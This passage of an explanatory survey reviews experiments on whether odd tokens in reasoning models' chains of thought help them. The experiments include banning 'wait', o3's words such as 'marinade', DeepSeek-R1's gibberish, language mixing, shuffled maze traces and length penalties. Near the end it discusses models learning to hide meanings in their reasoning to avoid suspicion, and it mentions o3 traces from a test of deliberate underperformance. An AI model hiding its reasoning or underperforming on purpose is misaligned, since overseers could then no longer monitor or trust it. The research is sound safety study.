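| They are better than no text | Delete them, or stop the trace before they appear |
| They are better than plain text | Replace them with ordinary wording of similar length, or make the model reason plainly |
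| The model needs them only out of habit | Train the model without them and see whether it does as well |

### Banning "wait"

The most thorough removal tests concern "wait" and similar words. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped several reasoning models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "maybe" and twelve other words. They chose the list from words that QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, often used in 32 runs on competition problems. Each time a model chose its next token, they gave the banned words such low scores that it almost always chose something else. They did this without retraining the models.

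The table shows accuracy before and after the ban on three mathematics competitions, with the change in the length of the reasoning in brackets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

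The small differences mean little, because AIME has 30 problems and each model attempted them five times, so two percentage points amount to three answers. Some of the gains may also come from shorter reasoning, since an attempt counted as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing its reasoning. Still, the models lost very little accuracy even though the ban made their text unfamiliar.

The models could still check their work with the words banned. In one example, Qwen3-32B rejected an invalid solution to an equation. "Wait" therefore seems to have been one of several ways to introduce a check. Reasoning as a whole clearly mattered, since QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.7% when a prompt made it skip much of its reasoning.

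Results on images were less favorable. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about pictures, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one test when its reasoning became 60% shorter. Across four image tests, it lost an average of 3.4 points. The ban may have removed useful checks along with the words, or left the model with too little reasoning.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that penalized eight words and phrases, including "wait", "hold on" and "okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed at any of five difficulty levels, while responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that shortening a small model's reasoning in this way slightly reduced its accuracy, though it remained more accurate than the model it started from.

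These tests use finished models. "Wait" could still have helped DeepSeek-R1-Zero early in training, before the model had other ways to start checking its work. A training run that banned the word from the first step would show whether reflection develops just as well without it.

### Putting odd words in a prompt

The same experiment is difficult to run on o3's vocabulary because OpenAI does not let outside users lower the probability of chosen words in its reasoning models. Outsiders could do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but Apollo Research and OpenAI did not find the odd vocabulary in it.

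One o3 user put the words into a prompt, scattering "disclaim", "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" through a request for a new kind of sudoku. o3 designed the puzzle without commenting on them. When the user substituted other out-of-place words, such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", o3 remarked on them and they influenced its output. The user guessed that the first set of words acts as padding, which has no ordinary meaning but nudges the model's internal activity in some simple direction.

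Another user repeated the prompt with "glitch", and o3 reacted much less, mentioning only a goal of "a more glitchy feel". A glitch is also a more natural theme for a puzzle than a disclaimer. When this user tried near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce" for "disclaim" and "sauce" for "marinade", o3 mentioned one of them briefly and misread the request. Users see only a summary of o3's reasoning, which may have left out comments on the odd words.

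The first user later found a reason to doubt the padding idea. In o3's published traces from a test of deliberate underperformance, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" came in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Interchangeable padding would be unlikely to settle into a fixed order. But training could still have reinforced the phrase without it helping the model, since training can reinforce four tokens in a row as easily as one.

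Even a careful version of this test would have limited value, because it measures how o3 interprets the words when a user writes them. They may have a different effect when o3 writes them in the middle of a problem.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1's gibberish

Jozdien, who had defended a version of the spandrel hypothesis, looked for strange reasoning in open models. In one experiment from the resulting paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, DeepSeek-R1 attempted 100 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual answer choices. GPT-4o rated how hard each trace was to read. The average illegibility score was 4.3, and some traces contained strings of unrelated words in several languages.

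nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and rarely seen such text. R1's weights are public, so many companies run the model on their own servers, and nostalgebraist suspected that a badly configured server had produced the gibberish. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jozdien's code with a different hosting company, Novita instead of Targon. Both seem to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision.

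| R1's results | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The gap in fully correct answers is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap in incorrect answers is harder to explain that way. It was widest on the questions with the worst original traces, those with an average score of at least 7, where R1 gave incorrect answers 78% of the time on Targon and 48% on Novita. The questions were the same on both, so their difficulty does not explain the difference.

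Jozdien found the rerun convincing and acknowledged that the paper did not support some of its claims. Jozdien had relied on the hosts' own labels, and wrote that measuring R1's accuracy on each host first would have been better. The remaining defense was that illegible reasoning might help the model while being worse than the legible reasoning it could have written instead.

nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun left this possibility open. It showed that R1 did better with plain text than with gibberish, but not whether R1 would have done even worse by stopping as soon as the gibberish began. nostalgebraist suspected that stopping would have made little difference, but had not tested it.

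The source of the gibberish matters more to the feedback explanation than its usefulness does. If a faulty server produced the gibberish, R1 did not learn it as a habit in training, and these traces are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

### What counts as illegible

Jozdien also pointed to two results that might still hold. In one, Jozdien took 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found almost no overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although clearer reasoning went with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others. In the other, QwQ-32B became less accurate when Jozdien cut off its traces where they became illegible. Cutting a trace also removes any sensible reasoning that would have followed, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the illegible words helped.

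*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, by another researcher, Bernick, describes an attempt to repeat the experiments. The attempt reproduced QwQ's high illegibility scores but not R1's gibberish. Bernick then looked at what GPT-4o was rating as illegible. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score. But another model, which Bernick used to translate a sample of the foreign-language passages, judged almost all of them coherent in context.

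Traces with many expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe I" also got higher scores. In these traces, a reader can follow the model revising its reasoning. Grading models gave considerably different scores to the same texts.

Bernick also tried a prefill test, giving QwQ a finished trace and having it write only the answer. Bernick repeated this several times for each trace and compared QwQ's accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect vanished when Bernick controlled for length. Longer traces contain more useful work and have more room for Chinese, hesitation and anything else that raises the illegibility score. Bernick reported this result only informally because of the doubts about the scores.

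Prefilling avoids part of the unfamiliarity problem because QwQ is given a whole trace of the kind it normally writes. To isolate the effect of the odd words, a researcher would have to prefill two versions of one trace that differ only in those words, since separate traces differ in too many other ways.

### How much the answer depends on the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how a model's answer develops as it reads its own trace. They cut the trace after each token, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with the full trace. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

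$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and pₖ is the answer's probability after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the answer's probability is 10% for the first half of a trace and 90% for the rest. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37 in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.18. CIR would be zero if the probability were 90% from the start.

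Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks and rewarded only its answers. CIR fell during training on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model worked out slopes and intersections that its answer depended on. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning turned into a vague plan.

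The model's unfamiliarity with traces that stop halfway cannot explain the low CIR scores. If such traces disrupted the model, its early answers should differ more from its final one, which would raise CIR. A score near zero means that the model was already likely to give its final answer before it wrote the reasoning.

The text might still have helped the model learn the task, as Biddulph suggested in the loan case. To check, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the original model's CIR was low and its traces were too vague for GPT-4o-mini to recover the answer from them alone, the models trained without reasoning did as well or slightly better, by about five points on average. On the remaining tasks, reasoning gave an 18-point advantage.

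On some tasks, the model kept writing text that it did not need for either answering or learning. This is some of the best evidence for vestigial reasoning under an outcome-only reward.

A high CIR is harder to interpret, because a model can depend on a text without benefiting from it. When Yu and colleagues added CIR to the reward, the model's answers came to depend more on its reasoning, but its final accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward. They consider the greater dependence an improvement, since the reasoning then better reflects how the model reaches its answer. Training could likewise make a model depend on a token habit without making it more accurate.

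Eight tasks with a CIR near zero did benefit from useful written reasoning, which the model had not found by itself. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, and then applied reinforcement learning. With 64 or 512 example traces, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any. Accuracy plateaued at about 30% without the examples and generally rose with their number, to as much as 63%.

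CIR applies to a whole trace, so a 2,000-token trace with a high score could still contain a hundred words that have no effect.

### Reasoning copied from the wrong problem

Text that makes no sense can still improve a model's answers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step.

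For comparison, they shuffled the search traces between problems. A model trained on this data learned to write the trace for an unrelated maze and then solve the maze it was given. They trained another model on only mazes and paths, without traces.

| Trained on | Tested on | No trace | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Mazes without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
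| Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Randomly placed walls | Not tested | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like mazes | Not tested | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on shuffled traces did far better than models trained without traces, and usually better than models trained on correct ones. On mazes without loops, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on shuffled traces to 99.5%, but all of its traces remained invalid. The model trained on correct traces reached 89.6%. When the training mazes had randomly placed walls, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the validity of its traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

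One possible explanation comes from *State over Tokens* (2025), which treats reasoning tokens as a way to carry a computation from one run of the network to the next. On this view, a token's contribution depends on how the network uses it, which may not match its English meaning, so "marinade" could in principle hold an intermediate result.

The maze experiment does not show that writing additional text in itself helps a model. The shuffled traces had a regular form, which seems to have mattered. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of shuffled traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The additional text may also have helped during training, by giving the models more examples of how mazes work. Testing a trained model without the traces would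 not settle this, because the model would face an unfamiliar format.

Given this experiment, o3's odd words might help the model even if readers find no meaning in them. If removing the words lowered accuracy, that would not show that they had a hidden meaning.

### Mixed languages

DeepSeek discouraged language mixing during training instead of banning it afterwards. It rewarded a model for keeping its reasoning in one language, and performance fell slightly. Because the model had trained with this reward, unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the drop than it would be after a sudden ban. But the reward also added a second training objective, which could have slowed the model's progress even if mixing languages was useless.

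Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, prevented QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ, from mixing languages. Without this ban, the model mixed languages on 77.4% of MATH-500 problems in Chinese and 0.6% in English. Restricting it to Chinese on the Chinese problems lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems. The same restriction raised accuracy on 118 fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination. This gain makes it unlikely that the ban always harms the model merely by making its text unfamiliar.

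Li and colleagues also tested individual switches by preventing or forcing each one and comparing the final answers. In a test set of 2,144 switches from MATH-500, 11% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 10% did the opposite and 79% made no difference. For 553 switches from the examination questions, the shares were 16%, 13% and 71%.

These counts include switches that the model would not have made by itself, so they don't directly measure the value of its habit. They also need a control that replaces a word with a synonym in the same language. Changing any token can change the rest of a trace, so some answers would flip even if language had no effect, and the control would show how many. The researchers did train a small classifier to predict useful switches, and using it to guide the model improved accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the examination questions.

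Li and colleagues tracked mixing on English problems across reinforcement learning checkpoints of Tina, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. This is the most interesting part of their work for the feedback explanation.

| Training step | Responses with mixed languages | Their average score | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
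| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | None left |

The feedback explanation predicts that a habit that accompanies success will spread until every response has it, so language mixing could have spread whether it caused the higher scores or merely accompanied them. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests only 64 responses per checkpoint, so the reversal at step 1,200 probably depends on nine responses without mixing. The high rate of mixing is also surprising, because the larger models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs never mixed languages on English problems in the same study.

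Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile some of the conflicting results. They restricted three models to particular scripts while solving logic puzzles in six languages. For Hindi puzzles, making the models reason in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to its original value. Latin or Chinese script also helped with Arabic and Japanese puzzles. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, the models did about as well when restricted to the question's script as with no restriction, but did worse when restricted to the other script.

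The benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows well, rather than from mixing languages itself. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing one. This explanation also fits the examination questions, where Li and colleagues think the model was stronger in Chinese but switched to English anyway. It does not account for DeepSeek's small loss, or for why Chinese-only reasoning did worse on MATH-500, where the model was about equally accurate in both languages. Xie and colleagues, cited by Wang, Lange and colleagues, also found that responses without mixing were more accurate on logic puzzles.

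### Whether a length penalty would remove useless words

Biddulph expects a length penalty to remove vestigial reasoning. How well it works should depend on how long the useless text is. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.1 for a 10,000-token rollout, or 0.00001 per token. If half of all rollouts succeed, chance has much more influence on a single useless word than the penalty does. The two would have similar effects only after the word had appeared about 2.5 billion times. A 500-token block of filler would need to appear only about 10,000 times.

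The penalty has a stronger effect on problems that the model always solves, because the rewards for those rollouts differ only by length. GRPO magnifies this difference when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the lengths in a group typically vary by 1,000 tokens, the effect of the penalty on one extra token would be distinguishable from chance after the token had appeared about a million times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training run had 5.3 million rollouts. A length penalty should therefore remove long repetitions fairly quickly but could leave scattered words in place for most of a run.

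It would do nothing about an odd word that replaces an ordinary one. "Overshadow" is a single token in o3's vocabulary, so the model saves no tokens by writing "override" instead.

Biddulph also worries that brevity would encourage hidden meanings. The post cites the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who would rather let models babble than teach them to choose their words carefully, because they might then also choose words that avoid suspicion. On the other side, it cites Lukas Finnveden, who argues that brevity makes hiding a message harder, because a longer text can hide the same message with less information in each word. Biddulph suggests paraphrasing each sentence during training, which would disrupt a code that depended on exact wording.

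Removing useless text can also remove evidence that a developer could use to learn how a habit formed. In the loan experiment, Biddulph expects that a length penalty would eventually leave no reasoning at all. The existing traces are unreliable, but they preserve some record of how the model once approached such applications.

### Which words have passed a test

The evidence of benefit is strongest for words that start a different way of working, such as the Python opening that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but harmed a related model. Reasoning in English has a similar effect on puzzles in Hindi.

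Banning "wait", "hmm" and other words of hesitation has shown no clear benefit from using them in mathematics, since models check their work about as well with other wording. Their role in reasoning about images is less certain. R1's gibberish was worse than plain text, and there is no good evidence that QwQ's supposedly illegible passages improve its answers after accounting for length.

No one appears to have run a comparable test on "marinade", "illusions" or "overshadow", the words that started much of the debate, or on "watchers", whose meaning shifted during training. OpenAI could take o3's traces on problems it sometimes solves and make three versions of each, with the odd words left intact, replaced by ordinary words, or replaced by random words of the same length. o3 would then continue each version from just after those words. If the ordinary words worked as well as the odd ones,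 o3 would not need its special vocabulary. If they worked less well, OpenAI could train o3 briefly on the plain versions and test it again, to see whether it had done worse only because it was used to the odd words.
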